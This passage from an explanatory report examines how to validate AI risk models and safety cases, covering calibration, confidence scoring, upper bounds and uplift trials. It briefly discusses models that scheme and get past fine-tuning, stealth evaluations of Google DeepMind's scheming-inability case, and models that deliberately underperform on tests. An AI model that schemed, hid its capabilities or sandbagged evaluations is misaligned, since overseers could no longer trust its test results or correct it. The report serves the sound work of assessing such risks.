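If the estimate of 1 in 10,000 in the invented safety case came from a simulation, its 90% interval might run from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 3,000. The reader's figure of 1 in 480 is far outside this interval, even though the simulation contains no mistake. More runs would locate the ends of the interval more precisely but would not move them towards 1 in 480.

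Wider input ranges don't necessarily help either. In the earlier example of a five-stage attack, the attack succeeded about 30% of the time, but a modeller who treated the stages as independent got 3%. The modeller could give every stage a very wide range around its 50% average, and the simulation would still return an average of 3% as long as it drew the five values independently.

SaferAI's simulation includes disagreement among experts, but they all estimate values for the same set of factors, so the range of results doesn't account for the possibility that the set is wrong.

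A simulation can include some model uncertainty if it draws on several risk models. Jackson and colleagues recommend this and point to weather forecasting, where Bayesian model averaging, a method that weights each model by its predictive skill, has produced well-calibrated probabilities. Weather forecasters can calculate the weights from past forecasts, but for AI catastrophes someone would have to choose them by judgement. The average also covers only the model structures that someone has built, and several risk models may give similar results merely because they are based on the same benchmarks and the same experts' opinions. Jackson and colleagues also consider disagreement between models useful, since it shows which structural assumptions affect the result most.

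### Objections to the correction

Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about a risk model should raise the estimate when the estimate is tiny, because almost any value of P(X|not A) will be higher than a tiny P(X|A). For ordinary probabilities, they accept that a flawed model might overstate the risk as easily as understate it, so doubt is no reason to raise the estimate. In the invented safety case, the total would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 12,500 if a failure of the risk model meant there was no risk, but would rise to 1 in 5 if it meant certain catastrophe.

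The objection is stronger for frequent harms. Suppose a risk model estimates that AI-enabled fraud will cost $100 million a year, but there is a 20% chance that the model is inadequate, in which case the true figure is equally likely to be half or double that. Correcting for this doubt makes the estimate less certain but raises it only to $105 million. The correction therefore matters more for safety cases about mass-casualty attacks than for those about phishing.

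Another objection is that the doubts never end, because the correction is itself an argument that may be flawed, and so is any correction to it. Ord and colleagues agree, and apply the point to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value. The one-in-a-billion estimate, which they had revised to one in a million, then becomes about one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's figure. In the AI example, a reader who gives the correction only a 50% chance of being right ends up at about 1 in 920. Some doubt always remains, but a reader can reasonably stop when further doubts would not change the decision.

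Some critics objected that the argument would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems equally dangerous and the two risks cancel out. This reply does not apply as neatly to AI, because an AI system could plausibly help an attacker, and withholding a system that would help defenders has risks of its own. The decision about deployment should take the risks of withholding into account, but they do not make the risk estimate more reliable.

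The most serious difficulty is that P(not A) and P(X|not A) are both guesses, and the second is even less reliable than the first. Ord and colleagues say that accurate values are very unlikely to be available, but that crude ones are enough to change how a reader treats a small probability. The table shows the total yearly risk under nine pairs of guesses when the modelled risk is 1 in 10,000.

| Chance that the risk model is inadequate | Yearly risk if so: 0.1% | Yearly risk if so: 1% | Yearly risk if so: 5% |
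|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 6,900 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 390 |
| 20% | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 480 | 1 in 99 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 40 |

All nine totals are higher than the modelled risk, and the highest is about 170 times the lowest. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, four of the nine pairs would allow deployment and five would not, so the decision depends on two numbers that nobody has measured. The formula therefore gives good reason not to read the risk model's output as a forecast, but it can't supply a replacement.

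### Stating confidence in the safety case

One remedy is for the developer to publish an estimate of P(A), the probability that its argument holds. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* on part of a published template for a cyber misuse safety case. They used Assurance 2.0, a framework developed by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby.

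Assurance 2.0 has three stages. The developer first builds the positive case, in which evidence supports the top claim through a series of logically valid steps, each with a side-claim explaining why it holds. Next, the developer and outside challengers look for defeaters and try to resolve them. Finally, the developer records the remaining doubts and judges whether the risk they pose is acceptable. A case receives a numerical confidence only after it has passed the tests of logic and evidence.

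The main claim in the safety case fragment that Barrett and colleagues studied is that, after a new kind of cyberattack appears, the developer will detect it and take the AI system offline within seven days. Three subclaims support this: monitoring detects the attack within one day (60%), staff update the safety case within five days (90%), and the system goes offline within one more day (80%). The researchers chose these probabilities, each conditional on the evidence, for illustration. Four side-claims also needed probabilities.

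They combined the seven numbers in two ways. The product method assumes the numbers are independent and multiplies them, which gave a confidence of about 20%. The sum-of-doubts method subtracts every doubt from 100%. The doubts added up to more than 100%, so the result was zero. To reach 95% confidence in this small fragment by either method, all seven numbers would have to be about 99.3%.

Ten subclaims, each with 95% confidence, are a simpler example of the problem. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. Adding up the ten 5% doubts gives a lower bound of 50%. Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions of this second method, but the bound holds however the subclaims are related. If the subclaims could fail only together, the chance that all ten are true would be 95%. The confidence in each subclaim therefore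 only narrows that chance to between 50% and 95%.

In practice, subclaims are seldom independent. In the seven-day fragment, the same staff and budget might support the monitoring, the update and the shutdown, so a shortage of either could delay all three. The calculation also penalises thoroughness, because every added claim that is at all uncertain lowers the total. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors raise a figure by hand to compensate, which reintroduces the subjectivity that a calculation should reduce.

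Even a reliable confidence figure would not show how high the risk is if the estimate is wrong. Suppose a reader is 95% sure that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000. If the risk is 1% when that claim is false, this possibility alone adds 1 in 2,000 to the overall risk, five times the claimed limit. The reader would need to be 99% sure to reduce that contribution to 1 in 10,000.

Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecaster who has been right 95% of the time when predicting sun. Developers have no comparable track record for AI safety cases.

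An AI model played the part of the experts and estimated how likely eight defeaters were to stand. It put seven of them between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, that models would scheme and get past fine-tuning, at 19%. Ten repeated runs gave similar answers, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points. The procedure is therefore repeatable, but the model could have made the same mistake in every run.

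### Criticism of confidence calculations

Graydon and Holloway reviewed quantitative methods of this kind for safety engineering in general and concluded that they "require further validation" before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. According to Barrett and colleagues, the review found that proponents usually illustrated their methods with examples instead of testing them by experiment or against historical cases. Some of the methods also gave implausible results. There are similar doubts about AI risk models themselves, so a developer who adds a confidence figure to a risk estimate may be using one untested calculation to support another.

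Bloomfield and Rushby expect Assurance 2.0 to avoid the criticism because it applies numbers only to arguments that have passed a logical review, and because its calculations are cautious. But they also say that the absolute values mean little and that assessors should use them only for comparisons, such as finding the weakest part of a case. That seems to rule out using these values for P(A), which has to be an absolute value.

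Practitioners share the scepticism. In an interview study of 19 practitioners, 13 had a negative view of quantitative confidence methods, five had no clear opinion, and one had a positive view. *Defeater Cards* (2026) adds that people can manipulate such measures to give an illusion of rigour.

Graydon and Holloway also doubted whether the work was practical for large arguments. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimated how long three methods would take. Six published cases had an average of 370 claims, pieces of evidence and defeaters. An argument of about that size would take an average of 13, 14 or 26 hours, depending on the method. These totals assume five minutes to judge each piece of evidence and half a minute for each decision about how claims combine. Five minutes may be enough to check that someone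 approved a document, but probably not to judge whether a red team resembles real attackers.

A single percentage also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. Under its usual settings, a reader with no evidence has an uncertainty of 1 and an expected probability of 50%. After 50 observations for a claim and 50 against it, the expected probability is still 50%, but the uncertainty is only about 0.02. The method also gives each inference its own opinion, so an assessor can trust the test results while doubting what they imply about deployment. This makes ignorance easier to see, but an assessor still has to judge how far each inference holds.

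### Confidence in Google DeepMind's case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) shows how much remains unresolved in a real AI safety case before anyone can calculate a confidence in it. The reviewers, who included Bloomfield, used Assurance 2.0 and spent about four person-months on Google DeepMind's argument that its model could not cause severe harm by scheming.

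They asked how much more likely each test result would be if the claim it supported were true than if it were false. They answered in words, on a five-point scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, because any numbers would have been highly subjective and the evidence overlapped. They rated the tests as moderate confirmation that the model lacked the relevant abilities on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak confirmation that it lacked them in deployment.

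In the published description of the tests, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) are much more confident. They write that a model that does not succeed on the tests is "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming in real deployment.

Part of the disagreement is over the assumption that severe harm requires stealth because ordinary oversight would otherwise prevent it. The reviewers offered two counter-examples in which people caused great damage without hiding anything. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a bad software release. Only the CrowdStrike failure, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone, exceeds the reviewers'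 own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. If the assumption is wrong, the model could be dangerous even if it fails every stealth test.

The reviewers did not quantify their confidence in the top claim. They said that assessing confidence is most useful once a case is logically sound and its defeaters have been dealt with, and this case had not reached that point. Google DeepMind had listed defeaters of its own but had neither quantified the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. The reviewers attributed these gaps to the state of the field rather than to one company.

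### Independent arguments

A second argument for the same conclusion reduces the doubt more directly than a confidence score does. Ord and colleagues praise a later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for giving three reasons why black holes made there would be harmless, all of which would have to fail before the conclusion lost its support. Several theories imply that such black holes would quickly decay. If they did not decay, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If both arguments failed, the survival of dense stars would show that the black holes grow too slowly to matter.

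If the invented AI case had a second argument, also with a 20% chance of failure and independent of the first, the chance that both fail would be 4%, and the total risk would drop from about 1 in 480 to 1 in 2,000. But two arguments about an AI system often depend on the same evaluations. If half of each argument's 20% chance of failure came from one shared flaw, such as a model that deliberately underperforms in tests, the chance that both fail would be about 11%, and the total risk about 1 in 830.

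### Conservative estimates

The other common remedy is to make the estimate conservative, so that any error is likely to overstate the risk. In their misuse safety case, Clymer and colleagues claim that the evaluations "conservatively bound" the risk for the following month. They have concrete support for parts of this claim. The developer hires red-team members for their skill at evading safeguards, pays them large sums when they succeed and gives them at least a novice attacker's resources. This team should get past the safeguards faster than most real novices.

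Expert assessment is the only stated support for the uplift model itself and the simulation of a sudden safeguard failure. The experts can't know that their values are on the high side unless they know roughly what the true values are, and they may not know that for a quantity like the number of secret attempts per year.

A choice labelled conservative can err the other way. In deployment, the developer repairs known weaknesses in the safeguards every 24 hours. During the red-team test, it also repairs them after every three harmful requests that get through, so the safeguards are stronger in the test than in deployment. Clymer and colleagues call the extra repairs conservative because experts judge that a novice would gain nothing from more than three answers a day. The extra repairs make no difference if the experts are right, but they make the assistant look safer than it is if the experts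 are wrong.

High inputs can also make an estimate far too high. If a modeller multiplies five inputs and sets each at twice its true value, the result is 32 times the true value. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies needlessly.

Any route to harm that the risk model omits lowers the estimate. Suppose the modelled routes carry a true yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, and cautious inputs raise the estimate 32-fold to about 1 in 3,100. If an omitted route carries a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, the true total is about 1 in 990. The estimate is then less than a third of the real risk, even though every input is too high. Ord and colleagues argue more generally that extreme values and cautious assumptions are not enough, because they do not protect against an error in the theory, the model or the calculation.

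Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on the risk. Modellers have to choose a small share of the possible scenarios, as SaferAI did with nine out of 560 combinations. There is no objective test of whether a selection is large enough. Even in cybersecurity, which has well-established catalogues of attacks, coverage is partial. For loss of control over an AI system, there are no past cases to build a catalogue from.

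A lower bound on risk can show that a system is too dangerous, but never that it is safe. If the bound exceeds the threshold, the real risk does too, and the developer must not deploy. But the real risk may exceed the threshold even when the bound does not. Jackson and colleagues conclude that lower bounds may be good enough for choosing which safeguards to improve first, while enforcing a threshold may require upper bounds.

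A true upper bound has to cover the possibility that the risk model is wrong. If nothing is known about the danger in that case, the only safe assumption is that P(X|not A) could be as high as 1. The formula then gives

P(X) ≤ P(X|A) + P(not A)

If there is a 20% chance that the risk model is inadequate, the upper bound on the risk is just over 20%, however small the modelled risk. Without an argument about what happens if the model is inadequate, the developer could bring the bound below 1 in 10,000 only by showing that the model has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being inadequate. Ord and colleagues assumed a chance that low for the Large Hadron Collider's safety report, but only for the sake of argument.

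Even a correct upper bound would not be a calibrated forecast. Suppose developers deploy 100 AI systems, each with a stated upper bound of 10% a year on the chance of a catastrophe and a true risk of 0.1%. All the bounds are correct, but someone who read them as forecasts would expect about ten catastrophes a year, when the true rate is one every ten years.

Bounds are also unreliable for comparing developers, because the gap between a bound and the real risk depends on how cautious each developer was. One system might have a true yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 and a bound of 1 in 100, while another has a true risk of 1 in 1,000 and a bound of 1 in 500. A regulator who applied a threshold of 1 in 200 to the bounds would block the first system and allow the second, even though the second is ten times as dangerous.

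## What it would take to call a risk estimate calibrated

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so it can only be checked over a series of forecasts. A single forecast of a 30% chance of rain is compatible with both rain and dry weather. Because a safety case usually contains just one risk estimate, a reader who wanted to call it calibrated would have to group it with many other estimates made by the same method and compare them all with what happened.

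### Calibration, accuracy, sharpness and coherence

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) defines calibration for a long, in principle infinite, sequence of forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for every probability ω, the forecast event happened in a proportion ω of the cases where the forecast was close to ω. The events don't have to be alike, so the definition could cover estimates for very different AI systems. *On Individual Risk* (2014) describes a weaker requirement, that the average forecast should match the overall proportion of events, as a minimal "sanity check" that discredits forecasts that fail it but does little to validate those that pass.

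Risk estimates can be calibrated without being accurate. Dawid points out that someone who forecasts the long-run frequency of rain every day is well calibrated. Similarly, a modeller who gave every AI system the average risk of all AI systems would be calibrated but could not tell a regulator which system to stop.

Such forecasts lack sharpness, which *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) defines as how concentrated the forecasts are. A forecast for a yes-or-no event is sharper the closer it is to 0% or 100%. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so an estimate of one in a million is very sharp even if it is wrong. The paper recommends looking for the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated.

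They also show that a standard check of calibration can miss serious errors. In one of their simulations, a forecaster gives each task at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are too high, another's are too low, and the third's are too spread out. Over 10,000 trials, the combined forecasts look almost perfectly calibrated. A pooled record of AI risk estimates could look just as well calibrated if some developers overstated their risks and others understated them.

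A forecaster is coherent if their probabilities obey the laws of probability, so that nobody can use those probabilities to build a set of bets the forecaster is certain to lose. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. He saw this as a problem for the theory, since real forecasters are often poorly calibrated. Coherence is therefore no evidence of calibration. The probabilities in a Monte Carlo simulation are coherent because they all come from one set of formulas, and they would still be coherent if every input were wrong.

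### Two scoring rules

A scoring rule measures accuracy by giving each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. Let p be the stated probability, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two most common rules are:

Brier penalty = (p − x)²

Logarithmic penalty = −ln p if the event happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it does not

Lower penalties are better. Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by stating the true probability.

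In a made-up example, it rains on 30 of 100 days. Sixty of the days have high air pressure, and it rains on six of them. The other 40 have low pressure, and it rains on 24.

| Forecaster | Forecast on high-pressure days | Forecast on low-pressure days | Average Brier penalty | Average log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 30% | 30% | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| Sharp | 10% | 60% | 0.150 | 0.464 |
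| Overconfident | 2% | 90% | 0.190 | 0.639 |

The constant and sharp forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, but the sharp one has lower penalties. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) explains that, among calibrated forecasts, the sharpest are also the most accurate. The overconfident forecaster is badly calibrated but has a lower Brier penalty than the constant one, because its forecasts separate wetter days from drier ones. The log rule puts the overconfident forecaster last because it penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier rule does.

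The choice of rule matters most for small probabilities. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) explain in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that the Brier penalty depends on the absolute difference between two forecasts, and the log penalty on their ratio. If the true chance of a disaster is 1%, a forecast of zero adds 0.0001 to the lowest possible expected Brier penalty, while a forecast of 3% adds 0.0004. The Brier rule thus ranks "impossible" above a reasonable estimate that is three times too high. *The problem with the Brier score* criticises the rule for results like this, which become more striking as events become more extreme. The log rule suits safety cases better because it gives a forecast of zero an infinite penalty if the disaster happens, and the worst mistake in a safety case is to rule out something that can happen.

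An improper scoring rule can reward forecasters for understating a risk. Earthquake researchers have ranked forecasts with a score modelled on betting, and Serafini and colleagues tested a version that compares each forecast with a reference model. They used a correct forecast of 0.1%, a rival forecast a third as high, and a reference model whose forecast was five times too high. Over 10,000 cases, the score would favour the rival about a third of the time and the correct forecast almost never.

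### Why rare events defeat the test

Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 1% per system per year. A forecaster who says 0.1% is wrong by a factor of ten, but their expected Brier penalty is only (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081 higher per forecast than that of a forecaster who says 1%. A single catastrophe would change the difference between their total penalties by about 0.018, more than 200 times as much, so which forecaster scores better over a short record depends on luck.

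The log rule is easier to interpret, because the difference between two forecasters' total log penalties is the logarithm of the odds that the record gives in favour of one over the other. Each catastrophe multiplies the odds in favour of the 1% forecast by ten, and each year without one divides them by about 1.009. The average gain per forecast is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.0141

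Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 1% per forecast and a forecaster says 0.1%. Odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the true figure correspond to a log-likelihood ratio of ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 213 forecasts to reach on average. About two catastrophes would be expected in that time, but there is a 12% chance of none, in which case the record would favour the forecaster's figure by about 7 to 1. If the true chance were 0.1% and the forecaster said 0.01%, it would take about 2,100 forecasts.

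Serafini and colleagues did a similar calculation for earthquakes. They compared a forecast of 0.1% with a forecast one third as high over 10,000 cases, and declared a winner only if a confidence interval for the difference in scores excluded zero. When 0.1% was the true probability, there was no winner 79% of the time with the Brier rule and 70% with the log rule. When the lower forecast was true, there was no winner about 85% of the time with either rule.

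No catastrophe of the kind considered in AI safety cases has been recorded so far. If each system's yearly chance of causing one is p, the chance of no events in n independent system-years (one system deployed for one year) is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. To support a claim that the risk is at most 1 in 1,000 a year, a developer would need about 3,000 system-years without an event, or a century with 30 comparable systems in use at any time.

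Even a correct claim could fail this test. If the true risk were exactly 1 in 1,000, there would be a 95% chance of at least one event in 3,000 system-years, and a single event would raise the requirement to about 4,700 system-years. A developer could expect to pass only if the risk were far below the claimed limit. Even at 1 in 10,000, there would be a 26% chance of an event.

A short record without events provides very little evidence about small risks. Dawid describes a forecaster who starts with no opinion about how often an event happens and learns only from the record. After r events in n trials, this forecaster puts the probability of an event in the next trial at (r + 1)/(n + 2). If each year is a trial, ten years without a catastrophe give a probability of 1 in 12 for the next year. A developer who claims 1 in 1,000 after the same ten years is relying almost entirely on the risk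 model.

The rule of three also works only if observers notice every event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers not to treat "zero events detected" as proof of safety, and to ask how thoroughly a study's investigators looked for events, in how many patients and for how long. If observers noticed only half of all AI-enabled attacks, the developer would need 6,000 system-years instead of 3,000. Observers also often can't tell whether an attack involved AI. Jackson and colleagues report that the usual databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record AI's contribution, even when other sources confirm it.

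### Systems that change and fail together

These calculations treat system-years as repeated trials of the same thing, but AI systems, attackers and defences all change within months. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models describe a likely attack against a fixed set of defences at a single moment. They doubt that one representative attack can capture the risk over even a year.

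Dawid's definition applies to forecasts about different events, so a modeller could pool estimates for many AI systems and test the method that produced them. But the method would have to stay the same long enough to build a record of estimates and outcomes. SaferAI's method needs benchmarks that leading AI models can't yet complete, so the modellers have to replace the benchmarks as the models improve and ask experts new questions about them. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop generally agreed that modellers should update a risk model whenever the evidence changes substantially. Such updates are sensible for safety, but they leave each version with a very short record.

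AI systems are not independent either. Many products are built on the same model, and one jailbreak may work on all of them. If ten products always fail together, 3,000 system-years of use count as only 300 independent ones, and the upper bound on the yearly risk rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A single system's results may also be related from year to year, since a flaw can stay hidden until someone gives the system an unusual task.

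### Outcomes that nobody observes

A risk estimate can also change the outcome it predicts. A developer that gets a high estimate will probably add safeguards or delay the release, and then nobody finds out what would have happened without those changes.

Suppose a risk model correctly gives each of ten AI systems a 20% chance of a serious incident in its first year. The developer responds with new safeguards that reduce the chance to 1% for each system. There would have been two incidents on average without the safeguards, but now there is a 90% chance of none, and critics may conclude that the original estimates were alarmist.

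Medical statisticians have the same problem with models that predict a patient's risk, because doctors treat the patients who are at high risk. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) explains that once a patient has received one treatment, nobody can know how that patient would have done with another. The estimated risk under the other treatment therefore can't be compared with an observed outcome. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) recommends stating exactly which treatment an estimate assumes. An AI developer could likewise estimate the risk of releasing a system with particular safeguards to particular users for one year. If the developer released the system on those terms, an observer could score the estimate.

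Stating the conditions makes estimates easier to score, but it doesn't provide the missing outcomes. If developers never release systems with estimates above the threshold, there will be outcomes only for the low estimates, and the high ones could all be ten times too high without anyone finding out.

Statisticians can sometimes fill such gaps by giving more weight to untreated patients who resemble treated ones, but only if every kind of patient had some chance of going untreated. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) could not rely on this method because the data did not support its assumptions, and describes evaluation that avoids circular reasoning as still "challenging". *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu, 2020) found that evaluations without data from actual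 interventions either measure nothing meaningful, need strong assumptions, or give only best-case bounds. The problem is worse for AI because a risk threshold is meant to prevent the release of any system above it. A randomised trial would solve the problem, but regulators could not run one because it would mean releasing dangerous systems at random.

Uplift is hard to check even when nobody intervenes, because after an AI assistant is released, observers can at best see the harm that happens with it, not the harm that would have happened without it. Jackson and colleagues expect this baseline to become harder to measure as criminals come to use AI routinely, until recruiting people for controlled studies may be the only way to estimate uplift.

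### The validation dilemma and its substitutes

Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with records of past floods. Jackson and colleagues explain that AI risk modellers can't do the same because the catastrophes they model have not happened and there are few good records of near misses. Even for ordinary cybercrime, damage estimates vary so much between sources that it is difficult to test a model against past years. Nobody can show that a risk model is valid without comparing it with the outcomes it is meant to help prevent. Some critics take this as a reason to keep such estimates out of policy.

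The workshop did not resolve the dilemma, but participants suggested several partial substitutes. One is sensitivity analysis, in which a modeller varies the inputs and sees how much the result changes. If a tenfold change in an input hardly affects the estimate, the modeller need not spend months measuring it. If a small change moves the estimate across the threshold, as a change in the share of persistent attackers did in the earlier worked example, readers know that the decision depends on a guess.

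Sensitivity analysis can't reveal an error in the structure of the risk model. The uplift model assumes the same number of attempts with and without the assistant, so varying that number won't show what happens if the assistant attracts new attackers. An input may also seem unimportant only because the formula uses it incorrectly.

Another substitute is to check whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the values. One way to rank the inputs is by Shapley value, a measure from game theory. Suppose AI raises the number of attacks from 10 to 20 a year and the chance of success from 1% to 3%. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.1 to 0.6. If the number of attacks changes first, it accounts for 0.1 of the increase, and if it changes second, it accounts for 0.3. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.2. The chance of success accounts for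 the remaining 0.3, so it ranks higher.

If several expert panels produce the same ranking, a developer has some reason to work on the highest-ranked factor first. But the ranking would be the same even if every successful attack did 100 times as much damage as the modellers assumed, so it can't show whether the total risk is below a threshold. Jackson and colleagues say that neither of these checks guarantees an accurate picture of real-world risk.

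They also value agreement between risk models about which safeguards would help most, even when the models' total risk estimates differ widely. Such agreement is useful for choosing safeguards, though models may agree because they share a mistake.

The most informative substitute is partial validation, which tests one part of a risk model against new observations. For example, researchers could measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers complete a task and compare the result with the experts' estimate. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing the two before adding the data to the risk model, because a model will fit the data used to build it. Unlike the other checks, partial validation can show that an estimate does not match reality, at least for the part tested and under the conditions of the test.

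However, confirming each part of an estimate does not validate the whole. In the earlier example of a five-stage attack, separate trials could confirm the average chance of success at every stage, and the modeller's figure for the whole attack would still be about ten times too low. Researchers would also have to test how the stages are related. Trials are even less help in estimating the number of attackers, because volunteers cannot show how many criminals will decide to act.

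### Whether calibration on frequent questions carries over

Forecasters could support their estimates of rare catastrophes with their record on questions that resolve quickly. A bad record would be a good reason to doubt those estimates, but a good record is weaker evidence for them, because forecasters can learn from feedback on frequent events and get almost none on rare ones. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that forecasting tournaments suit existential risk poorly because feedback is slow and short-term questions that can stand in for the long-term ones are hard to find.

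A 2022 tournament brought together 169 people, including subject experts and "superforecasters", who have proven records on general questions. The experts gave higher probabilities of long-run disaster than the superforecasters did, especially from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that the two groups performed about equally well overall. Their short-term records therefore give little reason to prefer either group's long-term estimates.

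Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested the calibration of AI models acting as risk experts in *Scalable Delphi*. In the Delphi method, experts revise their estimates after reading an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons. Lorenz and Fritz used panels of five simulated experts, each with a different professional background. They hid one result from a cybersecurity benchmark, showed the panel the remaining results, and asked it to predict the missing success rate. They did this for three benchmarks with 10, 20 and 23 AI agents. The test used only one round, so it did not cover the step in which experts read the summary and revise their estimates.

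To measure calibration, they sorted the predictions into ten equal ranges, from 0–10% to 90–100%, and calculated

calibration error = Σ (n_b/N) × |average prediction in range b − average result in range b|

where n_b is the number of benchmark tasks behind the predictions in range b and N is the total. For the two strongest models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the error was between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. Individual predictions missed by more, 4.5 to 6.1 points on average, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel within each range. This was still much better than predicting the average of the other agents, which missed by 12 to 20 points.

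These are good results for success rates spread across the whole scale, but they don't show that the panels could estimate the probability of rare events. A panel that said 0.1% whenever the true chance was 1% would be wrong by a factor of ten every time, but its calibration error would be only 0.9 percentage points, which is better than any of the reported results.

When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the panels' predictions became little better than noise. Most of the improvement came from revealing the agents' names, so the panels relied heavily on what they already knew about those agents. On one benchmark, the calibration gap was largest where the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the panel had seen. A safety case for a new and more capable system requires the same kind of extrapolation.

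Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's studies with human experts. As in SaferAI's own comparison, the simulated panels mostly agreed with the humans on probabilities but differed on quantities. Agreement with humans doesn't show that the estimates are calibrated, because no one has observed the true values. Jackson and colleagues add that using AI models to judge the risks of similar AI models is circular, and that more capable models might bias their answers.

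Rare, severe events can also dominate the expected harm. If 999 of every 1,000 AI-enabled attacks cost $1 million each and the last one costs $10 billion, that single attack accounts for about 91% of the total damage. But a sample of 100 attacks has a 90% chance of containing no such attack, so a risk model could fit the sample perfectly and miss most of the expected harm. Scoring rules also help less here. According to *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024), perhaps the most popular rule for forecasts of quantities can't distinguish between forecasts that treat extreme values differently.

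The simulated experts' ranges were less reliable than their averages. Each expert gave a range of plausible values, and the true value fell inside it only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as calibrated confidence intervals. In the repeated ransomware study, discussion reduced the average difference between experts simulated by the same AI model from 2.4 percentage points to 0.5, but the difference between the two models fell only from 4.8 to 4.4. A modeller who measured uncertainty by the final spread within one panel would therefore get a range that was much too narrow.

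## Experiments that test the link between evaluations and real performance

Researchers have begun to partially validate the risk models used for misuse. These risk models link an AI model's benchmark score to the performance of a person using it, then to that person's success at a physical or operational task, and finally to real-world harm. Randomised trials can test the middle of this chain. Researchers give a random half of the volunteers access to AI, so any systematic difference between the halves comes from the AI.

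### From a benchmark score to a person using AI

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested biology novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Participants had access to either large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) or only the internet, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without LLMs, while 47 with a science background and programming experience worked either with or without them throughout.

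Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores.

AI models working alone often did better than novices using AI. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading virologists averaged 22% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting and novices with AI averaged 28%, while the latest AI models scored 55–61% on their own. The novices had older models, which probably explains part of the gap.

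*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a medical trial, found a larger drop in performance. AI models working alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of the test cases. Members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than the control group. Standard medical benchmarks did not predict this failure.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing people alone, AI alone and the two together. Dividing the joint score by the score of people alone gives the uplift as a ratio. Dividing the joint score by the better of the two separate scores shows whether the person and the AI do better together than either does alone. In the medical trial, this second ratio was below 0.37.

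A risk model that predicts an attacker's success directly from a benchmark score assumes that the attacker can use the AI model's full ability. That assumption seems to have been too pessimistic for novices using the chatbots of 2025.

### The Active Site trial

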